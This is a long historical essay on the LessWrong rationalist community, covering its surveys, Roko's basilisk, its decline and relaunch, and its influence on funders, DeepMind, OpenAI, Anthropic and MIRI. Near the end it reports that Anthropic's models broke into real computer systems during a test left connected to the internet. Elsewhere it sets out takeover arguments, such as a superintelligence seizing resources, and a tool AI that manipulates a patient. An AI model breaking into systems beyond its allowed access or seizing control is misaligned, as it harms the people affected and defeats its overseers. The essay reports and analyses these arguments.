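Members began to organise local meetups, and by October 2011 travellers could look for a free bed through a LessWrong couch-surfing network. In that year's survey, 231 respondents said they had been to a meetup. In the 2013 survey, about 6% of respondents said they spent time with other members in person "all the time", and another 11% said they sometimes did.

Some members went further and rented houses together, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area. The growth of these group houses is poorly documented, and the timeline still lists it as a topic to add. Living together helps explain why people stayed, because leaving LessWrong could also mean leaving their housemates and, for some people, a partner or an employer. These ties could also weaken the website, because people who argued in person had less need to write their arguments down.

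### What the surveys show

Scott Alexander ran the first survey in the spring of 2009. According to *Survey Results*, 166 people answered, including 160 men and five women, and their average age was 27. *2011 Survey Results* covers more than six times as many people, with almost the same average age. The share of women had risen to 8%, and 89% were men. About a third of the respondents worked in or studied computing, 16% were in the hard sciences, and only 43 people worked on AI. More than 40% were students.

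The community's politics had moved away from the Extropians' libertarianism. In 2009 libertarians were still the largest group, at 45% of those who gave a readable answer. By 2011 their share had fallen to 32%, just behind liberals, with socialists at 27%. The longest-standing respondents were the most likely to be libertarians, and one reader suggested that they had come with Hanson's audience. Yudkowsky had more influence than Hanson on views of AI. In 2009, 85 of the 114 people with an opinion on the Singularity preferred Yudkowsky's version to Hanson's.

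From 2011, the survey included a question about catastrophes. In the 2012 version, respondents chose the disaster they thought most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Unfriendly AI was not the top answer in any of these three years.

| Most likely disaster | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% | 22.8% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% | 15.3% |
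| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% | 10.7% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

One reader of the 2011 results thought they looked bad for the Singularity Institute, since far more people had read most of the Sequences than had picked AI. Another replied that if 83.5% had picked AI, critics would have called that groupthink.

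The question's wording probably explains part of the result. The median respondent in 2011 expected the Singularity in 2080, and a quarter expected it in 2150 or later. That last group might not have chosen superintelligence even if they thought it the greatest danger, because they didn't expect it before the deadline. The question also asked which disaster was most likely, and an engineered pandemic might be more likely than an AI disaster but leave more survivors. Respondents with more karma, more reading and more time on the site were more likely to choose AI. The site may have persuaded them, but people who already feared AI may also have stayed longer.

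Alexander used the surveys to test calibration, one of the skills the site taught. In 2012 he asked respondents to guess the year of Thomas Bayes's birth to within 20 years and to say how confident they were. People who were about 50% confident were right 17% of the time. He called the results "atrocious" and found the same pattern among people who had been members for at least two years. Respondents had been slightly underconfident the year before, when the question was about the date of Newton's *Principia*. One question is a weak test of calibration, because if most people share the same wrong impression, in this case that Bayes lived later than he did, the group looks overconfident even if each person is well calibrated on most subjects. But the results were poor again in 2013, when the question was about the population of Europe. The surveys provide no evidence that reading the site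 improved people's calibration.

All these numbers come from people who chose to answer the survey. In 2012 about 1,390 accounts had posted at least ten comments, but only about 600 respondents had ever commented. Alexander also knew people whose lives centred on the community but who hadn't heard of the survey, because they spent their time in the chat channel or at meetups.

In the 2012 survey, the average reported IQ was 139, but only about a third of respondents gave a score, and people with high scores have more reason to remember and report them. A similar number took an online test for the survey and averaged 126. Alexander considered that test the least trustworthy of his measures, but noted that even its result was far above the population average of 100.

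Self-selection also makes it hard to measure growth. The next table combines the counts in *2022 Survey Results* with the figure for 2023.

| 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 | 1,503 | 3,083 | about 300 | 61 | 186 | 558 |

The community did not shrink as sharply after 2016 as the number of survey responses did. Different people ran the later surveys, as *The LessWrong Community Census* explains, and they reached different audiences. The 2016 edition was a "diaspora" survey for people who had scattered to other sites.

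In 2023 three-quarters of respondents to LessWrong's survey were cisgender men and 10% were women. Most respondents were between 25 and 35, and almost half lived in the United States. The latest published results, for the 2024 survey, came out in March 2025. Another survey opened on 7 December 2025, but *Surveys*, LessWrong's dated list of its surveys, still had no results for it in mid-2026.

### Roko's basilisk

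The site's most famous episode began on 23 July 2010, when a user called Roko published a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". It drew on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that LessWrong's members liked to discuss. A very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1 million if the predictor foresaw that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the second. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the second box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000.

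In the 2012 survey 61% of respondents would have taken one box and 7% both, with the rest unsure or not answering. People who take one box accept that it can pay to be a certain kind of person, because someone else has predicted what they will do. Roko applied the same reasoning to a future AI:

1. A superintelligence that wants to do as much good as possible would want to exist sooner, since every delay costs lives.
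2. People alive now can think about what such an AI would do.
3. If they expect it to punish everyone who knew about it and failed to help build it, some of them will help out of fear.
4. The AI might therefore follow a policy of punishing them, perhaps by tormenting simulated copies of them.

By this argument, only people who have heard of the idea are in danger, so reading the post would be harmful. The nickname "basilisk" comes from the mythical creature that kills with a look. Rob Bensinger, who worked for MIRI, wrote in 2015 that Roko had offered the scenario as a reason not to build that kind of AI.

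The argument is weak at the fourth step. Once the AI exists, everyone has already helped or not helped, so punishing them uses up resources and gains it nothing. In Newcomb's problem the predictor knows what the person will do, but people in 2010 had no such knowledge of an AI that nobody had designed. A person who ignores such threats also gives the AI no reason to adopt a policy of punishment.

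Yudkowsky made the first two of these objections himself. He also called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from the site. The ban lasted five years. Roko had mentioned that someone was having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky didn't want others to suffer the same way. He also worried that some other version of the argument might work.

The ban made the idea far better known than the post alone would have. Outsiders took the ban as proof that members believed in the basilisk, and the people best able to explain the argument's flaws could not do so on their own site. In 2014 *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". By 2018 it was familiar enough for Elon Musk and the singer Grimes to bond over a pun on it.

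Yudkowsky explained on Reddit in August 2014 that he had been shocked that anyone would publicly post an idea they thought was dangerous to its readers. He conceded that he should have made it clear that he didn't believe the argument. His explanation of his motives is reasonable, but the ban was a mistake even by his own standards, since he had spent years teaching people to answer bad arguments openly.

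Few members seem to have been frightened. Gwern Branwen, a prolific writer on the site, remarked that outsiders made many confident claims about the idea's victims without knowing any. But *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the founder of a splinter group later linked to several killings had been preoccupied with the idea.

### The scattering

At its height LessWrong had more than 15,000 page views a day. LessWrong's own history puts the peak in 2011–13 and the low point in 2016–17. At the end of 2012, Alexander estimated that the site had grown by at most 15% in a year, after growing by about 650% in the previous two. When he asked survey respondents to describe the site in a sentence, one wrote that it was "dying".

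Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences and was writing less for LessWrong. According to the site, MIRI now had enough support for him to return to AI research. According to a short history on the EA Forum, the effective altruists' discussion site, he turned mainly to fan fiction instead. He was doing both at the time.

CFAR was developing its techniques mostly offline, at workshops, and members in the Bay Area could talk in person. Prominent writers started their own blogs, where they didn't have to consider whether a subject belonged on LessWrong. The most important was Alexander's *Slate Star Codex*, which opened on 13 February 2013. He wrote about psychiatry, politics and medicine as well as AI, and soon a large part of the community was arguing in his comment section.

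Other members moved to Tumblr, Facebook, Twitter, a Reddit forum about Alexander's blog, or a chat service that opened in September 2015. The 2016 survey was meant to reach these people. It got 3,083 responses, almost twice as many as any earlier survey, so the community had evidently kept growing while people left its website.

Alexander could reach more people from his own blog than from LessWrong, but arguments spread across several blogs and a social network were hard to follow and harder to find again. In 2016 Salamon and a member called Vaniver began trying to revive the site. Salamon argued that the community needed one place where people could expect others to have read what came before. Not everyone agreed, and that June another member had published a post called "Revitalizing Less Wrong seems like a lost purpose".

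### The relaunch

A paid team led by Oliver Habryka rebuilt LessWrong from scratch. Habryka welcomed the first readers on 18 June 2017 at a temporary address, lesserwrong.com. The public test began on 20 September, and in October Yudkowsky started publishing a new book there in instalments. The new site took over the old address in 2018. Volunteers had maintained the old site in their spare time, while the new one had staff to fix faults, moderate disputes and commission posts.

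The team also tried to keep good posts from dropping out of sight within days, an old problem on forums. Each year, members review posts from an earlier year and vote on which have lasting value. The first review covered more than 2,000 posts from 2018. It used quadratic voting, in which each additional vote for the same post takes more points than the last. This lets members show how strongly they favour a post but discourages them from putting all their points on one. The team has printed some of the winning posts in books.

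The relaunch stopped the decline, but the site did not return to its old form. In *History of LessWrong*, a discussion of the site's activity data, one participant thought that the relaunch had clearly affected several measures but had only a small effect on the number of comments. He thought the loss of Alexander, whose posts had always drawn enormous numbers of comments, mattered more.

Most of the site's readers never write anything. In a typical week in late 2024, about 40,000 people visited without logging in, 4,000 logged in and 400 wrote comments, according to an answer in *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*. Alexander's audience appears to be much larger. *ACX Survey Results 2025*, from Astral Codex Ten, the successor to *Slate Star Codex*, reports 5,975 respondents, more than ten times as many as LessWrong's survey had in 2023. The two audiences overlap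 a good deal, since nearly half of the people who answered LessWrong's 2022 survey had also taken Alexander's that year.

The team now works as Lightcone Infrastructure, a Berkeley nonprofit that maintains the community's website. Since late 2022 it has also run the community's main meeting place, Lighthaven, a conference site in a former hotel called the Rose Garden Inn.

In 2018 the team opened the AI Alignment Forum, a companion site for technical work on making AI do what people intend. Every post there also appears on LessWrong, where most of the discussion takes place. The separate site exists largely for appearances, so that researchers can send colleagues a link to a site without posts on unrelated topics such as cryonics or dating.

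### How AI took over the site

AI was a minority interest on LessWrong for most of its history. The LessWrong team's *So, geez there's a lot of AI content these days* (October 2022) counts posts under the site's six main topic labels: rationality, AI, world modelling (how things work), world optimisation (how to improve them), community and practical advice. In 2021 none of the six covered more than 30% of posts. From April 2022 the number of AI posts rose sharply while the others stayed about level, and much of the time the front page was almost entirely about AI. AI's share was even higher among posts with higher karma.

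So the growth in AI posts did not reduce the number of posts on other subjects. Suppose that 30 of every 100 posts had been about AI, and that the other 70 kept coming at the same rate. AI posts would have to increase from 30 to 70 to make up half of the total. Someone who visited for the other subjects would still find as many posts as before, but would have to look for them among more than twice as many posts about AI.

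The team thought several developments had coincided that spring. Yudkowsky published two despairing essays about humanity's chances. Google's language model PaLM and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 appeared at about the same time and made his fears seem less remote. New training programmes were also producing full-time safety researchers, who posted their work on the site.

No yearly shares seem to have been published for 2023 onwards, so the exact extent of the change is unknown. *From Paperclips to Bombs* gives some idea of the volume. It analyses 884 posts labelled "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before and the year after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, an average of more than one a day.

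The LessWrong team considered AI the most urgent problem in the world, but they were uneasy about the number of posts about it. They feared that people with other interests would quickly leave. They also believed that the community's main advantage in work on AI was its habit of careful reasoning, which newcomers might never learn if the site stopped discussing it. One prominent AI researcher told them he disagreed. The team also admitted that the Sequences were in some sense out of date, because Yudkowsky had written them to correct mistakes people were making twenty years earlier.

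Some readers wanted the team to move all the AI posts to the Alignment Forum. The team declined because that forum was meant for a small selection of especially good work, and because most members would still be thinking about AI. The team shortened the introductory reading so a newcomer could finish it in a weekend, brought older essays back to the front page, and let readers raise or lower the ranking of any topic. In January 2023 it changed the default settings to favour posts on rationality and world modelling.

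The replies came from very different readers. One long-standing member came almost entirely for the AI posts, and thought the Sequences were well written but overconfident about how brains work. Another reader skipped nearly all the AI posts because so few cited earlier work that he couldn't tell new ideas from old ones. A third, a non-technical person in a rural area, felt unable to offer the field anything. Reading about AI made this reader severely anxious, and they still saw some of it after hiding the topic from the front page.

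## How the concern reached donors, effective altruists and AI companies

The Singularity Institute presented its concerns about AI online and, from 2006 to 2012, at a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit. The first took place at Stanford University, and its best-known speaker was the inventor Ray Kurzweil.

### Peter Thiel and DeepMind

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and an early investor in Facebook, was the Summit's main backer and also gave the institute more than $1 million over the years. But he didn't necessarily accept its argument. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, watched Thiel and Kurzweil speak at Summits and concluded that both disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which would be odd for someone who expected AI to be catastrophic by default.

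The most consequential meeting took place in August 2010. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were starting DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general AI, and needed an investor. Legg had already disputed Yudkowsky's arguments in the comments on his essays. After that year's Summit, Hassabis went to a party at Thiel's house in California, expecting about a minute with him. He had learned that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the bishop and the knight have the same value but very different strengths. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, citing *The New York Times*. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for around $600 million, Thiel's fund owned more of it than the three founders combined.

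Accounts differ on how much of this was Yudkowsky's doing. According to the database LittleSis, Hassabis met Thiel at Yudkowsky's conference, but Hassabis says they talked at the house. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with inspiring one of DeepMind's founders and helping the company reach Thiel. The Summit provided the occasion, but Hassabis had spent a year preparing and persuaded Thiel himself.

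### Jaan Tallinn

The institute's influence on Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, is much better documented. In a conversation with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn credited the institute with first bringing the problem to his attention. He valued the Summit as a place to discuss it, and wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave abnormally. He became a major donor to the institute and later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in the United States, according to Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

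Tallinn also invested in AI companies because he thought their technology was a threat. In Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he explains that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups. In 2021 he led the $124 million first funding round of Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees.

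People sometimes exaggerate Jaan Tallinn's role in DeepMind. In reply to a LessWrong post called *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn said that he had missed the first funding round, invested in the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company.

A stake that small gives an investor very little control. If a startup seeking $10 million has more offers than it needs, $1 million from an investor who worries about safety only replaces someone else's money. The startup will still build the same thing unless that investor has a say in its decisions. If the startup is short of offers, the extra $1 million helps it build faster. Tallinn now thinks his plan failed because the people running the companies were worried in private but resisted any step that would address the problem.

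### Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky had heard about AI risk from people in Yudkowsky's circle in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. A post on GiveWell's blog gave his view that AI had enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off (GiveWell 2010). But he didn't think donors could do much good through the Singularity Institute. In May 2012 he explained why in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which made three objections to the institute's argument.

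Karnofsky's first objection was that even a very careful attempt to build a Friendly superintelligence would probably end in disaster. He put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 90% even if the institute had a proof that its design was safe and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked it. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first, and quoted Wei Dai, who had noted that cryptographers still find mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, agreed that the problem was extremely hard but thought the objection mattered only if there was a safer way to build AI.

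Karnofsky distinguished between an *agent*, which works out the action that would best achieve its goal and takes it, and a *tool*, which only shows that action to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, but it has no goal that tricking a driver into taking that route would serve. Karnofsky thought an advanced AI could work the same way, and that people could use it to study safety before they built any agent. He complained that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea.

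Yudkowsky replied that "just show people the plan" is simple in English but hard to turn into a safe program, because the program has to predict how people will react to what it displays. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the tool tells him he will soon die of it because it predicts that he will kill himself on reading this, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. People would also be unable to check many useful answers, such as a DNA sequence that is supposed to produce a cure for cancer. And most software acts without human approval, as when a car adjusts its fuel mixture.

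Muehlhauser added that agents are more powerful than tools, so even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection, arguing that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent to gain power wouldn't use a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy would be security measures.

Both sides were partly right. Companies first sold language models mainly as assistants that answered questions, and researchers learned a lot about safety by experimenting on them, much as Karnofsky had hoped. Companies later gave the models the ability to act, because customers will pay for finished work.

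His third objection was that the institute was preparing for one very specific future. He compared some of its work to designing Facebook before anyone used the internet, and thought there was an over 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant or unimportant. Muehlhauser answered that the institute wanted specialists who could judge any AI design, and that the danger didn't depend on a very fast takeoff. He added that if hardware was already plentiful when somebody found the right program, one AI could be copied until there were ten billion. Karnofsky's forecast looks wrong, because AI companies now employ many people to work on whether their systems' goals match what people want. He was closer to right in predicting that the institute's own theories would find little use.

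Karnofsky also criticised the institute as an organisation. Muehlhauser had read a draft and conceded most of these points.

| Karnofsky's complaint | The institute's reply |
|---|---|
| It had published an enormous amount without making its case clearly | Partly true; clear writing takes time and money, and more was on the way |
| Few impressive people endorsed its arguments | True; it hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements |
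| It avoided tests that could show whether it was succeeding | It should test itself where it can, but forecasts thirty years ahead give no quick feedback |
| Its staff believed, on little evidence, that they were unusually rational | They probably were more rational than most people, but had often overestimated themselves |
| It spent more time on LessWrong and teaching than on research | A research team would need a few million dollars a year and enough able people, so it had to build a movement first |
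| In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, 22% of that year's budget | The board reported the theft although it expected donors to punish the institute; it was now hiring a bookkeeper |

Some supporters told Karnofsky that such an important goal deserved money even if the chance of success was tiny. He rejected that argument, and so did Yudkowsky and other leading figures at the institute, who thought the chance was substantial. Karnofsky advised donors who worried about human extinction to put their money in a fund and wait for a better organisation.

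Over the next year, the institute handed the Summit over to Singularity University, an unrelated school, and in January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and made mathematical research its main work. Karnofsky kept talking to its staff, and in October 2013 he brought two scientific advisers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, to a meeting about its strategy. In the transcript (Open Philanthropy, 2013), Yudkowsky says that his next task is to write up the unsolved problems of Friendly AI, perhaps starting with a rough version on Facebook.

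### What *Superintelligence* changed

In *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press in 2014, Bostrom argued, as Yudkowsky had, that intelligence doesn't determine a mind's goals, and that most goals would give a machine reasons to protect itself and gather resources. A project far enough ahead of its rivals might therefore produce a machine that nobody could stop. Little of this was new to LessWrong readers. When Karnofsky skimmed the book before its release, he thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though Bostrom stated it more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it.

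Public figures praised Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. This response mattered a great deal to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. His *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) explains that since 2007 he had assumed experts ignored MIRI because they had strong counterarguments they didn't bother to state. A prominent book from Oxford should have drawn those counterarguments out, but the criticisms he saw didn't convince him, and no AI researcher used Karnofsky's own distinction between tools and agents. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

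In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about AI. Afterwards many researchers signed an open letter on making AI beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research. Karnofsky admitted that the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom, but what he heard about the conference convinced him that the hidden counterarguments didn't exist. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016), he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise.

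He also had technical reasons. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, so it may be easier to build a good agent this way than a good tool. He had also expected people to be able to read an AI's reasoning, but the networks researchers were now training were very hard to inspect.

Karnofsky's change of mind is good evidence that the book and the conference influenced an important donor, but weaker evidence that the argument was right. Experts may have lacked a good reply because they hadn't thought about the argument, which is how Karnofsky himself explained their silence.

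### Effective altruism and the grants of 2016

Effective altruists were taking up AI risk at about the same time. Many had started with charities whose results can be measured, such as those that hand out mosquito nets. The discussion of giving overlapped with LessWrong from early on, and the site held a contest for the best article on efficient charity in 2010. Two of the movement's main organisations, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours, became full-time in 2012, and the name "effective altruism" caught on in 2013. In a January 2014 conversation with Karnofsky, Yudkowsky said he knew Karnofsky's views on existential risk mostly from the Effective Altruism Summit (Open Philanthropy, *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky*, 2014).

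A rough calculation shows why the subject appealed to them. Suppose $1 million spent on research lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives on average, at $125 each, while the best health charities need several thousand dollars to save a life. The difference is far larger if future generations are counted too, as in Bostrom's argument. But nobody can measure whether a research grant lowered the risk by one in a million, by a tenth of that, or at all, whereas researchers can count the deaths that mosquito nets prevent. Karnofsky had complained about this lack of feedback in 2012.

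By 2016 Karnofsky was in charge of a great deal of money at Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It chooses causes by how important they are, how neglected they are and how much progress seems possible. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority in 2016 and that Open Philanthropy was making a larger "bet" on it than on its other causes.

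Some of the money went to the rationalists' own organisations. CFAR, which ran the rationality workshops, received $1,035,000 over two years. Of this, $120,000 was for a summer programme for mathematically gifted teenagers in Europe, and most of the rest was for better pay, new staff and outside accountants. Open Philanthropy thought that CFAR's management fell below its usual standard, but wanted the workshops to draw talented people into work on AI risk. It also believed that the workshops had played a significant part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, based on comments by the physicist Max Tegmark and conversations with CFAR, which was not a neutral source. If this is right, CFAR's teaching contributed to the conference that later helped change Karnofsky's mind.

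MIRI received $500,000 after a much harder examination. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics reviewed five recent results that MIRI submitted, and an Open Philanthropy staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research. Open Philanthropy judged the total output comparable to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within twenty years. This was a serious criticism, given how AI has developed since. However, one of the five results, a paper on computer-checked proofs, impressed its reviewer.

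MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they didn't have time for enough discussion. If so, outsiders would have almost no way to tell good work of this kind from bad.

Open Philanthropy made the grant anyway because it was unsure of its own judgement, and because MIRI had been writing in depth about the problem since 2001, when very few others were. It complained, however, that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some AI researchers more dismissive of the problem. It considered giving $1.5 million a year but settled on $500,000. According to MIRI (2016), this was still its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy (2017) renewed its support with $3,750,000 over three years, and Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two.

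Friendship may also have played a part. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation of both 2016 grants, had worked at Bostrom's institute and shared a house with Karnofsky. Karnofsky called his changing social circle a relatively minor influence. The harsh review of MIRI's research suggests that friendship didn't determine its conclusions, but friendship may have affected which organisations were reviewed so carefully.

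### The routes into OpenAI and Anthropic

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. Both men had publicly recommended *Superintelligence* by then, so Bostrom's influence on them is well documented. Hagey also traces part of OpenAI's origin to Thiel, whose complaints about technological stagnation steered Altman towards ambitious technologies, and who talked with him about DeepMind's progress.

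In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, sixty times its first grant to MIRI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed in the announcement that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Years later the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century* discussed whether he regretted the grant.

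Christiano is the clearest example of someone who brought the community's ideas into a company. He had worked with MIRI on its mathematics, and in 2013 he was extending a result from one of its workshops. Among the advisers who reviewed MIRI in 2016, he was the most optimistic about its work. At OpenAI he led research on making language models do what people want.

Dario Amodei's connection is looser. He met MIRI's staff in 2013 and reviewed their papers in 2016, as did Chris Olah, another of the advisers. This contact shows that Amodei knew MIRI's arguments well, but not that MIRI persuaded him, and the advisers mostly doubted its research. The Amodeis, Olah and several colleagues later left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. The belief that advanced AI might be catastrophic if its goals were wrong reached the companies, but MIRI's mathematical programme for preventing this mostly did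 not.

### Whether the warnings sped up AI

Altman wrote in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get money when few investors took general AI seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman often teases his critics, but the record supports a good part of this claim. Thiel's investment in DeepMind came through the Summit. Worry about AI also led people to start competing companies. Musk helped start OpenAI partly because he feared what DeepMind might do under Google, and Anthropic's founders wanted a safer company than OpenAI.

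Safety research also made AI more useful. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and colleagues published a method in which people compare two examples of a system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways that model rates highly. Christiano wanted a way to teach goals that nobody can write down. Five years later OpenAI used a version of the method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's success started a race among the largest technology companies.

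A counterargument is that most of this would have happened anyway. Researchers with no link to the community showed in 2012 that large neural networks trained on graphics chips could recognise images far better than earlier programs. Google had started a deep learning team in 2011, and in 2017 its researchers invented the kind of network that today's language models use. Hassabis had wanted to build general AI long before he met Thiel. By 2013 Google was buying companies to get deep learning researchers, so even if Thiel had refused, DeepMind's founders might have found support within a few years.

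The warnings therefore probably led to DeepMind and OpenAI being founded earlier, and they strongly influenced who would lead the field. But the chips, the data and the main discoveries came from elsewhere. The same warnings also inspired safety research, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how these effects balance out.

### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI gradually gave up hope of solving the problem in time. In 2020 it told supporters that its main new line of research had largely failed. Yudkowsky had hoped in 1999 that politicians would stay out of the way, but in March 2023 he wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large AI training runs and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put public communication and policy ahead of research.

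In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a *New York Times* bestseller. Its argument has four main steps:

1. Developers don't write a modern AI's goals. They train a huge network until it performs well, and they can't read off what it has come to want.
2. Training for one thing can produce a desire for another, as the case of evolution and contraception shows.
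3. A superintelligence with goals that nobody intended would take the energy and matter people need to live, and people couldn't stop it.
4. People can't learn from that mistake, because nobody would survive the first one.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt the work, with monitoring of the computer chips it requires. The first step in their argument describes current systems accurately, and researchers have found many small examples of the second. The fourth is the most disputed. Critics argue that if AI improves gradually, developers can find and correct mistakes in weaker systems before they build stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a method that works on an AI too weak to take over may fail on the first one strong enough to do so, and that nobody can test the method under those conditions beforehand.

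### The scrutiny of September 2026

The warning that reached the most people came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician with no public profile. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and wrote on X that it and his former employer OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which models acquire their basic abilities. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, Anthropic disclosed in the same week that its models had, for the fourth time, broken into real computer systems during a security test left connected to the internet by mistake. The public therefore already had a reason to worry when it read Coxon's post. Dario Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

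Reporters and critics soon looked into Coxon's past. The fullest profile, Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, reports that he read *Superintelligence* at school and later joined a circle of rationalists in London who wanted to remake British government. He lived at Newspeak House, a residence for people interested in technology and politics. Logan Graham, who now tests Anthropic's models for dangers to national security, went to parties on its roof, and Amodei's chief of staff once stopped by. Nothing in the profile suggests these acquaintances affected his decision. Coxon said he relates to rationalists but opposes some practices associated with them, such as polyamory and veganism.

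In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026) described Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had entered the industry and then chosen when to act, with the backing of an organised movement. Goertzel had argued with Yudkowsky on SL4 in 2000 and was later the Singularity Institute's director of research. Part of Goertzel's charge is well supported. Coxon asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and they quickly spread his message. Some of them work for nonprofits whose funders have ties to effective altruism.

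The evidence doesn't suggest that Coxon joined the companies as part of a plan. He says he decided to leave on his own. Former colleagues remember him as a normal researcher who wasn't especially vocal about safety, and when a friend urged him to give up pretraining because it might be dangerous, he stayed. He switched to safety research only a week before he resigned. Some critics suspected a stunt to raise Anthropic's value, but Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he left before any of his shares vested, so he wouldn't profit.

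Other writers turned from Coxon to the movement. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) argued that the rationalists' history matters because people who came out of the community now want the public to trust them about AI. That is a good reason to check their claims, but their ties to the community can't show whether AI is dangerous.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10% unless there is stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Hubinger knows the company's models well, but he used to work at MIRI. He and Coxon both knew the argument before they worked on these systems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the conclusion from the models alone.

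## Ideology, religion or research community: rival accounts of the movement

The attention the movement received in September 2026 revived an older argument about what kind of movement it is. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres had given the most sweeping answer in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They argued that rationalism belongs to a bundle of ideologies, which they named TESCREAL, that drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

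### The TESCREAL thesis

The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermism is the belief that the effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Cosmism, in the version Ben Goertzel promotes, looks forward to people merging with their technology and spreading through space. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series of articles on eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by influencing who has children. Gebru's research institute presents the paper, in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

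1. Eugenicists in Britain and America wanted to produce a better kind of human being through selective breeding.
2. Transhumanists kept that aim but replaced breeding with technology.
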